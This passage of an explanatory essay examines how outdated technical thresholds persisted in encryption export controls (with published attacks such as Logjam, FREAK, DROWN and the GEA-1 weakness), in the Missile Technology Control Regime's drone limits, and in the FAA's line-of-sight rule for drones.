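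The ruling lasted less than five months. On September 30 the Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) granted a rehearing before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. By then the White House had announced its new policy. The lawsuit may have led the government to act sooner, but the withdrawn opinion was not binding, and software companies had been pressing for the same change for years.

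### The weak keys stay in the software

A browser and a web server begin a secure connection by agreeing on how to encrypt it. The browser sends a list of the methods it supports, and the server picks one. A technical standard, formerly SSL and now TLS, sets the rules for this exchange. The 1990s versions included deliberately weak "export" methods to satisfy the export limits. Repealing the limits in 2000 did not remove those methods from the standard or from the software that followed it. Many server operators left them on so that old browsers could still connect. They considered this safe because most modern browsers would never ask for a weak method.

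Three attacks showed that it was unsafe. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described one of them, Logjam, which exploits Diffie-Hellman, a method of agreeing on a key.

Small numbers show how the method works. The browser and the server openly agree on a prime number, say 23, and a base, say 5. The browser secretly picks 3, raises 5 to the third power and sends the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 10. The server secretly picks 7 and sends 17, calculated the same way. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and divides by 23. Both get a remainder of 14, which becomes the basis of their key. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 10 and 17, but has to work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 10. This is easy with a prime of 23 and very hard with a large enough one. Export rules capped the prime at 512 bits, or about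 155 decimal digits.

An attacker can use mathematical methods that are much faster than searching through 2⁵¹² numbers. Most of the work in these methods depends only on the prime, so someone who does it once can then fairly quickly break any connection that uses the same prime. A great many servers shared the same few primes.

The attacker must be able to alter the traffic between the browser and the server, as the operator of a wireless network can. The attack has four steps.

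1. The browser asks for ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The attacker changes the request so that it asks only for the export version.
2. The server sends back a 512-bit prime with a digital signature. The signature does not cover the name of the method that the server has chosen.
3. The attacker relabels the reply as ordinary Diffie-Hellman and passes it on. Most browsers at the time accepted any prime of 512 bits or more, so the browser continues.
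4. The attacker works out the secret, calculates the key and poses as the server.

Adrian and colleagues scanned the internet in March 2015. About 539,000 of the million most popular web domains had secure sites. Of these, 8.4% supported export Diffie-Hellman, and 92.3% of those used one of the same two primes. The team ran the first part of the calculation in idle time on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores and the rest on a smaller cluster. The calculation took about a week for each prime. After that, they could find the secret behind a single connection in 34 to 206 seconds, with a median of 70.

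Seventy seconds is a long time to wait for a web page, but the team could keep Firefox waiting by sending it harmless warning messages that reset its timer. Some programs that run unattended will wait as long as necessary. The team also did the calculation for a third prime, which the FBI's public website used for ordinary connections until April 2015, and decrypted their own test connections to the site.

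In the first version of the paper, from May 2015, Adrian and colleagues reported a median of 90 seconds and said they could attack 6.9% of popular secure sites. The final version, from October, gives 70 seconds and 7.8%. The percentage rose because the team had done the calculation for only the more common of the two export primes in May, and for both by October. Of the 8.4% of popular secure sites that were vulnerable, 82% used the more common prime and 92.3% used one of the two. In a 2019 update, Adrian and colleagues estimated that newer software and hardware had cut the week of preparation to about two days.

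The most common prime first appeared in the Apache web server software in 2005, five years after the government had stopped requiring encryption that weak. By then the export method was part of the standard, and the Apache developers supplied a prime for it.

Adrian's conference talk *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* describes the other two attacks. FREAK, from March 2015, works much like Logjam but against RSA, another way of exchanging keys. It depended on a bug that made some browsers accept a 512-bit RSA key they had not asked for. An attacker could break that key for about $100 of rented computing. On March 3, 36.7% of secure servers with trusted certificates supported export RSA. A week later, after the news was out, the figure was 6.5%, and a year later it was 1.8%. Adrian thinks FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted its export rules before engineers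 drafted the standard.

DROWN, an attack from March 2016, exploits SSL version 2, which dates from 1995 and had a useful life of about a year. The protocol's export method sent all but five bytes of the key in the open, leaving 40 bits secret. An attacker records a modern connection, then sends carefully altered copies of part of it to a server that still supports version 2. The server's replies gradually reveal the connection's secret. The attack works even if the recorded connection was to a different server, as long as both servers use the same private key, so an old mail server could expose a well-run website. Because of this key sharing, 33% of secure web servers were vulnerable, though only about 17% still supported version 2.

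The harm may have been small. The Logjam team thought criminals had probably not used the attack widely, because it takes considerable skill. But operators and browser makers had to repair a large part of the web because of limits that had ended fifteen years earlier.

### A phone cipher with a hidden limit

The export methods in TLS were labelled, so an operator who knew what to look for could switch them off. Users of GEA-1, a cipher for mobile data on early digital phones, had no such warning. Its key is 64 bits long, but Stennes, Rotella and colleagues (2021) showed in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* that an attacker can break it with about 2⁴⁰ trials, as many as a 40-bit key would need. Searching all the 64-bit keys would take about 17 million times as many.

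GEA-1's weakness is unlikely to be a coincidence. In the talk *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2*, Leurent (2022), a member of the same team, reports that the team generated a million random ciphers of the same type to see how often such a weakness arises. The weakest had 55 bits, compared with 40 for GEA-1. The design document required that the cipher "should be generally exportable", and in France 40-bit encryption became exportable in 1998. After the team published, TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design* quoted a spokesperson who agreed that export rules had "limited the strength of GEA-1".

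Ruhr University Bochum (2021), where some of the team worked, reported that phones still contained GEA-1. Most networks had replaced it with newer ciphers, although some apparently still used it as a fallback. The standards body decided that future phones should also drop GEA-1's successor, GEA-2, which the team had broken by a harder method.

### What the controls bought

Defenders argued that the controls had given the intelligence agencies more time. In 1996, a large share of the messages they intercepted worldwide was unencrypted, and American products dominated the market. But senior intelligence officials told the Council that their ability to listen in would decline in the long run whatever the government did.

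The Council's committee agreed that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption worldwide. Rather than look for a separate encryption program, most people use whatever is built into their word processor or browser, and American firms made most of that software. Critics pointed to a survey that had found 1,181 encryption products around the world, but a government study published that January had found no general-purpose foreign programs with encryption built in. Some of the separate foreign products were also poor. One British program accepted a one-character key, though the committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average.

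Still, the government's case has two large weaknesses. Hardly anyone in the United States was using encryption either, though no rule stopped them, so indifference must explain some of the delay abroad. And the major powers, which had inspired the original fear, designed their own ciphers, so the controls did little against the greatest threat. They probably worked best against smaller governments, companies and individuals, who had to use what they could buy.

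There is no public account of how many years of access the export rules gave the NSA, the agency that intercepts foreign communications, or to whose messages. When the president moved encryption to the Commerce list, he also ruled that courts could not consider whether foreign buyers could get equivalent products elsewhere, because the facts were classified. Some evidence suggests that the NSA also had other ways to read messages. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a wealthy state could afford the preparation needed to break a 1,024-bit prime, twice the export length, and thought that leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency having done it. If so, the NSA could read some traffic whose encryption the export rules had never weakened.

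The controls worked abroad and did harm at home because people use the default. American shoppers downloaded the same weak browser as foreign officials. The committee concluded that policy should encourage the wide use of encryption. Tech Monitor reported that the committee recommended making 56-bit DES easy to export and raising the limit periodically as technology advanced. That would have kept the rule closer to the computing power of the day. But each new limit would probably have added another export method to the standards, which engineers would later have had to remove.

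## Drones classed as nuclear missiles

In 1987 the United States and six allies agreed that they would almost never export a missile able to carry 500 kg for 300 km, because it could deliver a simple nuclear bomb. They set the same limits for unmanned aircraft, which were then mostly simple machines like flying targets. Large drones now track hurricanes, watch borders and fire small guided missiles, then land and fly again. The largest can also carry 500 kg for 300 km, so until 2020 American officials reviewed requests to buy them as they would requests for missiles able to carry a nuclear bomb.

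The drone limits are harder to change than the 40-bit limit on encryption, which officials could revise whenever they liked. The drone limits belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which now has 35 member countries and changes its rules only when all of them agree.

The regime is voluntary, not a treaty. Members share written guidelines and a technical list, and each applies them through its own export laws. No international body checks compliance or punishes violations. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes the list's two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with major parts such as rocket stages. Members promise a "strong presumption to deny" these exports, whatever the buyer's purpose, with exceptions only on "rare occasions".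 They may never export factories for making these items. Category II covers less sensitive parts and materials, many with civilian uses, and drones that can fly 300 km with lighter loads. Each government decides on these exports case by case.

### A bomb's weight and the length of Korea

The founding fear was that more countries would put nuclear warheads on missiles. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, traces it to the late 1970s, when Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India were developing rockets while pursuing civilian and suspected military nuclear programs. The Soviet Union was also selling Scud missiles to Arab countries. American officials realized that a buyer could claim Western missile technology was for civilian use and collect it piece by piece. In November 1982 President Reagan ordered them to limit the spread of missiles that could carry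 nuclear weapons.

Officials then had to define such a missile. Speier (1995) gives a first-hand account in *The Missile Technology Control Regime*. He was a Defense Department official who spent ten years helping to design, negotiate and run the regime. In a passage reprinted in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, he describes a working group that met on June 3, 1983, and tentatively chose three figures.

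- *A payload of 500 kg.* A staff member in a group at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory estimated the lightest nuclear payload that countries of concern were likely to develop in the medium term. The answer was 450 to 1,000 kg, and the working group chose a figure near the bottom.
- *A range of 300 km.* The group looked at Korea, the smallest theater to which it expected nuclear-capable missiles to spread. A military planner there would want launchers well back from the border zone and targets well beyond it, which came to about 300 km.
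- *An accuracy of 10 km,* meaning that half the missiles would land within that distance of the target. A 20-kiloton bomb that usually missed by more would do much less damage to a spread-out city.

The regime's founding governments kept weight and range in their definition and left out accuracy. Bowen says the range referred mainly to the Middle East. Speier's version is more likely to be right, since he worked on the figures and explains the reasoning. The same limits later applied in Korea, where an arrangement with the United States restricted South Korea's own missiles to 500 kg and 300 km from 1997 to 2012.

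In 1987, both figures were good proxies for the ability to deliver a nuclear weapon. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the Scud was then the only widespread ballistic missile over the threshold. Bowen gives its range as 280 km, but its usual warhead weighed more than 500 kg, and it would fly farther with a lighter one. Missiles were also too inaccurate to be worth building without a very large warhead, so a missile program was a good sign of nuclear ambitions. Precise guidance has since made missiles with small conventional warheads useful.

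In 1993 members extended the regime to missiles that could deliver chemical and biological weapons. Category I still uses the weight of a primitive atomic bomb, which has no bearing on those weapons.

### Why a surveillance drone crosses the line and a fighter does not

The drones of the 1980s had a lot in common with missiles, as CNAS (2017), another Washington think tank, points out. They generally made one-way trips. Modern surveillance drones come back, but the features that make them useful also put them over the regime's limits. A drone that can watch an area for a day while cruising at 300 km/h has enough fuel to fly 7,200 km in a straight line, 24 times the range limit. To see well from a great height, it needs heavy cameras and radar, and an aircraft that can lift 500 kg of cameras can also lift a 500 kg bomb. The limits depend on what a machine could carry, whatever its owner's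 purpose.

Fortune's *The 1987 missile treaty holding back America’s drone industry* (2013) gives the example of the Global Hawk, an unarmed American drone in Category I that the Air Force uses for surveillance and NASA has used to track hurricanes. The political scientist Michael Horowitz notes that it carries much of the same equipment as the U-2, a crewed spy plane. In the same article, Horowitz (2017) grants that somebody could put a nuclear weapon on a drone and fly it into a target, but adds that the same is true of crewed aircraft, which the regime does not cover.

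When the American government announced the regime, an official gave two reasons for leaving out manned aircraft. Bowen reports that the first was the greater "speed and surprise" of missiles, and the second was that governments had traded aircraft for decades, in a market worth tens of billions of dollars a year that no workable controls could cover. The first reason does not fit a propeller-driven drone, which is slower than any modern fighter. The second concerned trade rather than danger. The rule was therefore under-inclusive from the start, since a fighter can carry a nuclear weapon, and became over-inclusive when drones came to resemble manned aircraft.

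The limits also covered purely defensive weapons, because a booster that lifts an interceptor could also lift a warhead. CSIS reports that the State Department for years opposed exports of Arrow 3, an Israeli system for shooting down ballistic missiles, before Germany could buy it.

### Who sells armed drones

CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) lists 633 transfers of military drones between 1995 and September 2023. Since 2018, Turkey, China and the United States had together made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65% of these sales, China 26% and the United States 8%. The percentages exclude other sellers, such as Israel and Iran, and count sales, not aircraft.

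China's drone sales peaked in 2014, and by 2021 Turkey had overtaken it. All six countries that acquired their first military drones in 2022 bought the Bayraktar TB2, an armed Turkish model. By March 2025, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation*, 48 states operated reusable armed drones of this general kind, and 23 of them had bought their first from Turkey.

The leading exporters differ in figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, where the United States and Iran account for 86% of military drone exports (Udinmwen, 2026, *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia*). Those figures mostly reflect supplies to the two sides of the war in Ukraine, so the CNAS figures are better evidence of which sellers a country turns to when it wants armed drones of its own.

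### How much of this the regime caused

CNAS blames the regime for much of the American decline, arguing that American adherence to it gave rise to competition from China and Turkey. CSIS says Ukraine was flying Turkish drones when Russia invaded in February 2022 because the regime had restricted American ones.

Turkey does not fit this argument well. It has belonged to the regime since 1997, and its TB2 drone carries only about 150 kg, which puts it below Category I and outside the presumption of denial. Turkey got ahead by selling a smaller drone that was cheap, arrived quickly, and had performed well in front of buyers in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. The presumption would not have stopped an American company from offering a drone of that size.

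In July 2020 the United States stopped applying the presumption to drones slower than 800 km/h, including the MQ-9 Reaper, its best-known armed drone. But CNAS found that the country still rarely exported armed drones over the next three years. Other policies held exports back, partly out of fear of losing advanced technology. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that Washington has kept large drones from Ukraine for that reason.

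Three years may be too short a test, though, because arms sales take years to arrange. Also, according to CSIS, the State Department's nonproliferation offices wrote the instructions for the 2020 policy and added delays and conditions, which would mean that habits formed under the old rule persisted.

The case against the regime is stronger for large drones. The Congressional Research Service notes that press reports and outside experts name China as an exporter of Category I drones, although China promised in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint says that the United Arab Emirates and countries in Eastern Europe had struggled to get the best American models. Saudi Arabia asked for more than 100 Reapers in 2025. American firms probably lost some large sales to buyers like these because of the regime, but it explains little of Turkey's success with a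 small drone.

### Reading around the text

The United States first tried to change the limits by agreement. At the regime's annual meeting in October 2017, its officials proposed moving any air vehicle slower than 650 km/h to Category II, according to a Defense News story reposted by SDQuebec. In March 2018 they made a fuller proposal, which raised the speed limit to 800 km/h and excluded cruise missiles. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Christopher Ford (2020), the State Department official responsible, lists five meetings of technical experts and two full meetings of the members that discussed the idea, along with countless private talks. Many members supported it, but a single objector can block a change. Ford blamed "foot-dragging" and hinted at a "bellicose geopolitical revisionist", presumably Russia, which is a member.

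On July 24, 2020, the United States announced that it would reinterpret the existing text. Ford argued that evidence can overcome any presumption, as when a court convicts a defendant it had presumed innocent. Members had wrongly come to treat the presumption of denial as a ban, he wrote, although the guidelines leave each export to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. The United States would now regard the presumption as overcome for drones with a top speed below 800 km/h. Officials would still review each sale and require promises about how the buyer would use the drones.

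Ford's reading is defensible, but it stretches the wording of the guidelines. They allow Category I exports on "rare occasions", but his policy lifted the presumption of denial in advance for a whole class of aircraft.

He also concluded that rules based on fixed technical figures will work less well as technology advances, but his remedy was another fixed figure, this time for speed. It was a new proxy for the likelihood that somebody would use a drone to deliver a nuclear weapon, and it lasted five years. President Biden kept it and, in a January 2025 memorandum, added a test based on the buyer, telling officials to be more flexible with partners that had strong export controls of their own. ExecutiveGov reports that the memorandum covered military missiles and space rockets as well as drones, but still ruled out the transfer of complete factories.

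On September 15, 2025, the second Trump administration dropped the speed limit too. The State Department said it would review drone requests much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft, case by case under its general arms sales policy. An American official told Reuters that the change would make the United States "the premier drone provider". Kuramitsu reports that it would also open the way for the Saudi order.

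The regime's design explains why the United States reinterpreted the text. Amending it requires the agreement of 35 governments, while no court or inspector can overrule one government's reading. Leaving would have meant giving up a standard that American officials still use to criticize other countries' missile sales. The drawback of reinterpretation is that members can now read the same words differently without the others' consent, whereas an amendment would have given them all the same new rule.

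### What changed in 2026

The regime held no annual meeting in 2025 because members could not agree on who would chair it, according to the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. Nine EU countries' applications to join have been blocked for years.

National rules have moved much faster. In January 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department eased export controls on some civilian drones, including some with lighter payloads and a range of 300 km, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements for Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026). In August it raised the flight time at which its national security controls begin from 30 minutes to three hours and removed a test of how well a drone copes with gusts of wind. The department wanted to stop restricting features that are now widely available, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls*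 (2026).

Drones with a range of 300 km or more are still subject to missile controls. Those that can carry 500 kg for 300 km are excluded from a new shortcut for exporting certain military models to close partners. The export rules for a drone in 2026 therefore still depend on figures that a Pentagon working group chose in 1983.

China, which is not a member of the regime, announced its own revision on October 19, 2026. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the revision tightened controls on some higher-risk drones and simplified exports of products now common in civilian use. Two governments updated their own thresholds within a single year, while the regime's members have failed to agree on a new one for drones since 2017.

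### The case for the old rule

The regime has served its original purpose well. Tom Karako, who wrote the CSIS paper, wants to overhaul or abandon the regime, but he credits it with slowing missile programs and helping to roll some back, in countries such as Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. One reason is a rule that members may not sell an item that another member has refused to sell, so no country profits by being lenient. In a CSIS discussion, *MTCR Reform* (2025), he adds that a 2004 agreement used the regime's limits to decide which missiles Libya could keep.

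Bowen also concluded that after ten years the regime had dramatically slowed the spread of missiles. By then Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, all former targets, had joined. He records failures too. Firms in Western Europe supplied Argentina's Condor II rocket after several of their governments had joined the regime, and American intelligence found that the project was meant to give Egypt and Iraq 200 missiles each. In 1988 it became public that China had sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,700 km. The regime could not stop a seller that had not joined it, but Bowen found that it made ballistic missiles much harder for poorer countries to develop, because doing so became more expensive and more politically damaging.

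This record is about missiles, so it does not show that the limits were right for drones. Defenders of the limits have worried that a buyer could turn a large drone into a cruise missile, but according to the Congressional Research Service, studies by the research organization RAND in 2014 and 2018 played down that risk.

Vann Van Diepen's argument about precedent has held up better. He led the American government's work on the regime from 1991 to 2006. In February 2018 he warned that relaxing Category I for drones could legitimize relaxing it later for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, because armies increasingly use those too. The reasons for freeing drones, that they are widespread, usually carry conventional explosives and will be sold by rivals anyway, also apply to many missiles.

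Events since then support him. The January 2025 memorandum already covered missiles and space rockets. *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls* (Flatoff, 2025) reports Van Diepen's objection that Western governments had always opposed Iranian and North Korean space rockets on the ground that space rockets and ballistic missiles are interchangeable. If Washington now makes exceptions for its friends, other governments can do the same for theirs. Karako called the September 2025 change "wholly insufficient" and proposed a strong presumption of approval for missile sales to close allies. A bill in Congress, H.R. 3068, would end the presumption of denial for NATO members and other allies, according to Capitol Releases.

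Another defense of the export controls is that armed drones kill civilians. Turkey has supplied them to at least ten African countries since the start of 2022, and Drone Wars UK reports that several of those countries have caused significant civilian casualties in strikes on insurgents. Drones may also lead governments to use force more often. The analyst Micah Zenko told the Arms Control Association that the United States had carried out 375 drone strikes in Pakistan and would never have flown that many missions there with crewed aircraft.

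These deaths are a serious reason to control armed drones, but the regime's founders had a different one. The regime's defenders, like those of exclusive radio frequencies, therefore need a new argument for an old rule. The old limits serve the new purpose poorly, since they restricted exports of the Reaper while the TB2, which is too small for Category I, spread across Africa. A rule meant to protect civilians would have to consider how the buyer fights. American reviews of fighter sales do consider human rights, as Karako points out, and drones will now go through similar reviews. But those reviews cover only American exports, and many of the drones in Africa's wars are Turkish.

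## The rule that a drone pilot must see the drone

In the United States, anyone who flies a small drone for work must keep it close enough to see without any aid except glasses or contact lenses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted this requirement in June 2016 in Part 107, its rule for drones under 55 pounds. Some of these drones can now follow a route by themselves and detect certain aircraft miles away, but their pilots must still be able to see them.

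The export limits on military drones had no built-in way to change, but the FAA expected Part 107 to become outdated. When the FAA released the rule, its administrator, Michael Huerta, said "This is just our first step", according to In Compliance's *FAA Releases Rules for Commercial Drones*. The rule also let operators apply for permission to depart from it. More than ten years later, the FAA has not finished the replacement, Part 108.

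### From the cockpit to the ground

The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), which contains Part 107 and the reasons for it, identifies two dangers of having no pilot aboard. The person flying the drone might not see a crewed aircraft in time to avoid it, and the radio link might fail, leaving nobody in control of the drone. The FAA addressed loss of control with limits such as a top speed of 100 mph and a ban on flying over bystanders. Its main protection against collisions was the requirement that the pilot see the drone.

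That requirement grew out of an older duty called "see and avoid", under which everyone operating an aircraft must watch for other aircraft. The FAA gave the duty its present form in 1968 by combining two earlier rules, one of which was meant for pilots too preoccupied with "cockpit duties" to look out of the window. Officials acknowledged in 2016 that the earlier rules were written for aircraft with a pilot on board, without considering technology as a substitute for human eyes. They concluded that a small drone could not comply, because its pilot does not have the view from a moving aircraft. Crewless ships have a similar problem with rules that require a lookout.

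Congress had suggested a way around this in 2012, when it told the Secretary of Transportation to determine which drones could fly safely. The law listed "operation within visual line of sight" among the factors to consider, and the FAA made it a requirement. The pilot, or an observer helping the pilot, must watch the drone well enough to know its position and direction, look out for other aircraft, and make sure the drone endangers nobody.

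Pilots avoid collisions by seeing other aircraft, and the requirement to see the drone is a proxy for that. If the drone is near enough to see, an aircraft about to hit it usually is too. The FAA agreed with a commenter that the watcher should scan the whole sky and not stare at the drone.

In 2016, requiring the pilot to see the drone was a reasonable proxy for being able to spot other aircraft. The FAA pointed out that a person on the ground can look all around the drone, while a cockpit blocks part of a pilot's view. Narrow-angle drone cameras covered 30 degrees or less from side to side, compared with nearly 180 for human vision, and wide-angle ones made distant aircraft hard to pick out. Companies suggested radar-like laser sensors and other detectors, but none supplied the data the FAA needed to set a standard for them.

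Farm and oil groups asked for an exception over private land, such as land along pipelines and utility lines, where an owner could keep people away. The FAA refused because its main concern was other aircraft, which a landowner has little power to keep away.

### Sixty miles of power line

Suppose a utility wants to inspect 60 miles of power line with a drone that flies at 20 mph and has enough battery for the job. The pilot stands under the line, flies the drone as far as it stays visible, brings it back, and does the same in the other direction. Packing up, driving to the next stop and starting again takes 15 minutes. The FAA set no maximum distance between pilot and drone, but commenters who wanted one suggested limits from 1,000 feet to 3 miles.

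| Distance at which the pilot can see the drone | Stops | Flying time | Moving and setting up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | 159 | 6 hours | about 40 hours |
| Half a mile | 60 | 6 hours | 15 hours |
| 3 miles | 10 | 6 hours | 2.5 hours |
| No need to see it | 1 | 3 hours | 15 minutes |

The last row assumes that somebody collects the drone at the far end. A drone two feet wide looks as small at half a mile as a quarter does at about 100 feet, and at three miles a normal eye could not make it out. So the half-mile row is probably closer to real conditions than the three-mile row.

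Extra observers along the route would not help, because the drone must also stay close enough for the pilot to see it. In sparsely populated areas the crew may fly the drone from a moving vehicle, which saves a lot of time if a road follows the line.

The inspection drone may be able to detect other aircraft better than its pilot can by eye. Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts their position, altitude and speed at least once a second, and a drone can carry a receiver. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a drone operator whose aircraft detect these broadcasts from a few miles away, early enough to change course. For traffic that broadcasts, requiring the pilot to stay within half a mile of the drone adds little safety, so the rule is over-inclusive. But the pilot may be the only protection for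 a crop duster without a transmitter.

### Permission case by case

An operator who wants to fly a drone out of sight can ask the FAA for a waiver by describing the flights and submitting evidence that they would be safe. The FAA can add conditions to the waiver. Officials called waivers a "bridging mechanism" that would let people use new technology before the next rule was ready.

By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight, according to GAO. Most relied on receiving ADS-B broadcasts. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry association AUVSI, counts 657 active waivers in 2025, 88% more than a year earlier. That figure is probably lower because it excludes expired waivers. Both figures are small beside the FAA's forecast of more than a million commercial drones by the end of 2025, although one waiver may cover many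 flights.

Waivers were hard to turn into general permission. The drone maker DJI suggested in its comments on the 2016 rule that inspectors routinely approve every operator who met certain standards. The FAA answered that admitting whole categories of drones would require a rulemaking with public notice and comment. Ski resorts also wanted special treatment, but the agency replied that safety depends on where and how a drone flies, and that it did not know whether all ski areas were remote.

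### The replacement

The FAA began work on a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight in 2021, and an advisory committee delivered its recommendations in March 2022. In May 2024 Congress gave the agency four months to propose a rule and 16 months after that to finish it. The FAA published its proposal on August 7, 2025, nearly 11 months late.

The proposed Part 108 would let drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including their loads, fly up to 400 feet above the ground without anyone keeping them in sight (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). Operators would need a way to detect and avoid other aircraft.

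A June 2025 executive order called for the final rule within nine months, according to FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. The FAA closed public comments in October, but in January 2026 it reopened them until February 11 to ask again about location broadcasts and which aircraft should give way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

On July 10, 2026, the final rule went to the White House office that reviews regulations. The FAA missed Congress's December 7 deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*), and the rule was still under review on the morning of December 8.

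### Who gives way

Under Part 107, a drone must give way to every other aircraft. Part 108 would keep that duty toward crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists the places where drones would also have to yield to aircraft that do not broadcast: around airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace near busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast would generally have to give way to the drone.

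Many low-flying aircraft do not broadcast their position. Gliders and balloons often have no electrical system to power a transmitter. Crop dusters and some helicopters never enter the airspace where the FAA requires one. Some police and military aircraft may lawfully fly with theirs off.

Drone companies argue that the other ways of finding these aircraft work less well. People who study or use the equipment told GAO that cameras can mistake birds for aircraft, microphones pick up wind and highway noise, and ground radar has a short range and is hard to move. Extra sensors also make a drone heavier, so it does more damage in a collision. The FAA's answer to pilots is a cheap portable transmitter that would work in any aircraft and let the pilot carrying it keep priority over drones.

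Pilots of crewed aircraft object that they cannot give way to a drone they cannot see. The FAA acknowledged in 2016 that, because of the difference in size, a drone's pilot would probably see a crewed aircraft before that aircraft's pilot saw the drone. Crewed aircraft also cannot easily detect drones electronically, because the FAA generally forbids small drones to transmit on ADS-B. Large numbers of them could overload the frequencies.

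Officials had noticed much the same problem in the 2022 committee's advice, which also called for aircraft that weren't broadcasting to yield. They told GAO that the committee had not accounted for the limits on low-flying aircraft without transmitters, or for police and military flights with their transmitters turned off. The FAA then proposed a version of this idea, with the exceptions for certain places and the portable transmitter.

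That transmitter is not ready. An earlier FAA standard for a simple beacon never led to a product, partly because of development costs. When the FAA tested portable ADS-B devices in 2024, the signal weakened depending on where in the cockpit the device sat, which way it faced and how the aircraft was built. Some pilots also do not want a device that lets others track them.

AOPA (2025), the largest of the private pilots' groups in the dispute, wants priority to keep depending on how easily an aircraft can maneuver. A balloon, for instance, cannot steer out of the way. The group also wants drones to detect every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. AOPA reports that organizations for firefighting, farm and medical pilots, balloonists and parachutists signed on to its concerns. In 2025, 20% of crop-spraying operators reported an unsafe encounter with a drone, up from 11% in 2023, according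 to AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season*.

The inspection drone could also face conflicting right-of-way rules. Part 108 would create "shielded areas" close to structures such as power lines, where drones would not have to yield. But NAAA (2026), which represents crop-dusting pilots, points out that another part of the proposal would still give priority there to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. The drone's operator and the pilot could then each expect the other to yield.

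The business aviation group NBAA would avoid the dispute by having every aircraft share its position, so that drones could keep clear of them all. That would be simpler, but balloonists and glider pilots would have to carry equipment they have never needed.

The pilots have the better argument about who should yield, because the proposal gives the duty to the person less likely to see the danger. The drone companies have a fair point about the weight and reliability of extra sensors. The FAA could answer much of the pilots' objection by delaying the change in priority until they can buy a portable transmitter that works, but this would not address the part about police and military flights.

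Part 108 also risks becoming outdated in the same way as its predecessor. It would make broadcasting a new proxy, this time for whether a drone can detect an aircraft. But the FAA told GAO that it expects to need a different technology that lets drones and other aircraft communicate in both directions. The proposal leaves some room for this by accepting FAA-approved alternatives to ADS-B.

### Did the waivers keep the old rule alive?

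Waivers may help explain the long delay. The companies with the most to gain from flying drones out of sight could get permission, so they had less reason to demand a new rule. Officials could also tell anyone who complained to apply for a waiver.

Waiver holders have a stake in the proposal, which would stop the FAA from issuing new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups found no clear way for existing holders to move to Part 108 and asked for an easier route for operators with good safety records.

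But they were asking for a better replacement, and drone companies have kept pressing the government to finish one. When the December deadline arrived, AUVSI urged the administration to publish the rule because operators had "built their plans around it". The timing also doesn't fit the theory. If the association's 88% growth figure is right, there were only about 350 active waivers in mid-2024, when Congress ordered the FAA to act. The number of waivers then rose quickly while demand for a new rule also grew.

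Unsolved safety problems explain more of the delay. To approve a waiver, the FAA needs to know that one operation is safe under particular conditions, but a general rule has to work for operators all over the country, including in places where crop dusters fly without transmitters. In 2016 the agency lacked the data to set such a rule. In December 2025, Transportation Department officials told GAO that ADS-B alone was still not reliable enough for drones to avoid other aircraft, since it misses aircraft that do not broadcast and depends on GPS signals that can fail.

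Safety cannot explain everything, though. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 exceptions, so it might have written a narrower rule for the easiest cases, such as flights in remote areas with little traffic. Waivers probably made it easier to put off writing one. They also took staff time. Officials told GAO that they had used their limited resources for the new rule and waiver approvals instead of planning the two-way technology. But flights under waivers also gave the FAA evidence for Part 108. Companies delivering packages in North Texas, often under waivers, showed that operators could manage much of their own drone traffic.

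One commenter on the 2015 proposal for Part 107 asked the FAA for something like a sunset clause, under which requirements such as line of sight would end on a fixed date unless experience justified keeping them. The FAA set no such date in the final rule. It pointed to its long-term plans for drones, which it was updating, and said that it regularly reviews its regulations. A fixed date would have forced an earlier decision, but if the line-of-sight requirement had expired before the FAA had a substitute, drones could have flown out of sight among aircraft that they had no reliable way to detect.

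## Genetically modified organisms and gene editing

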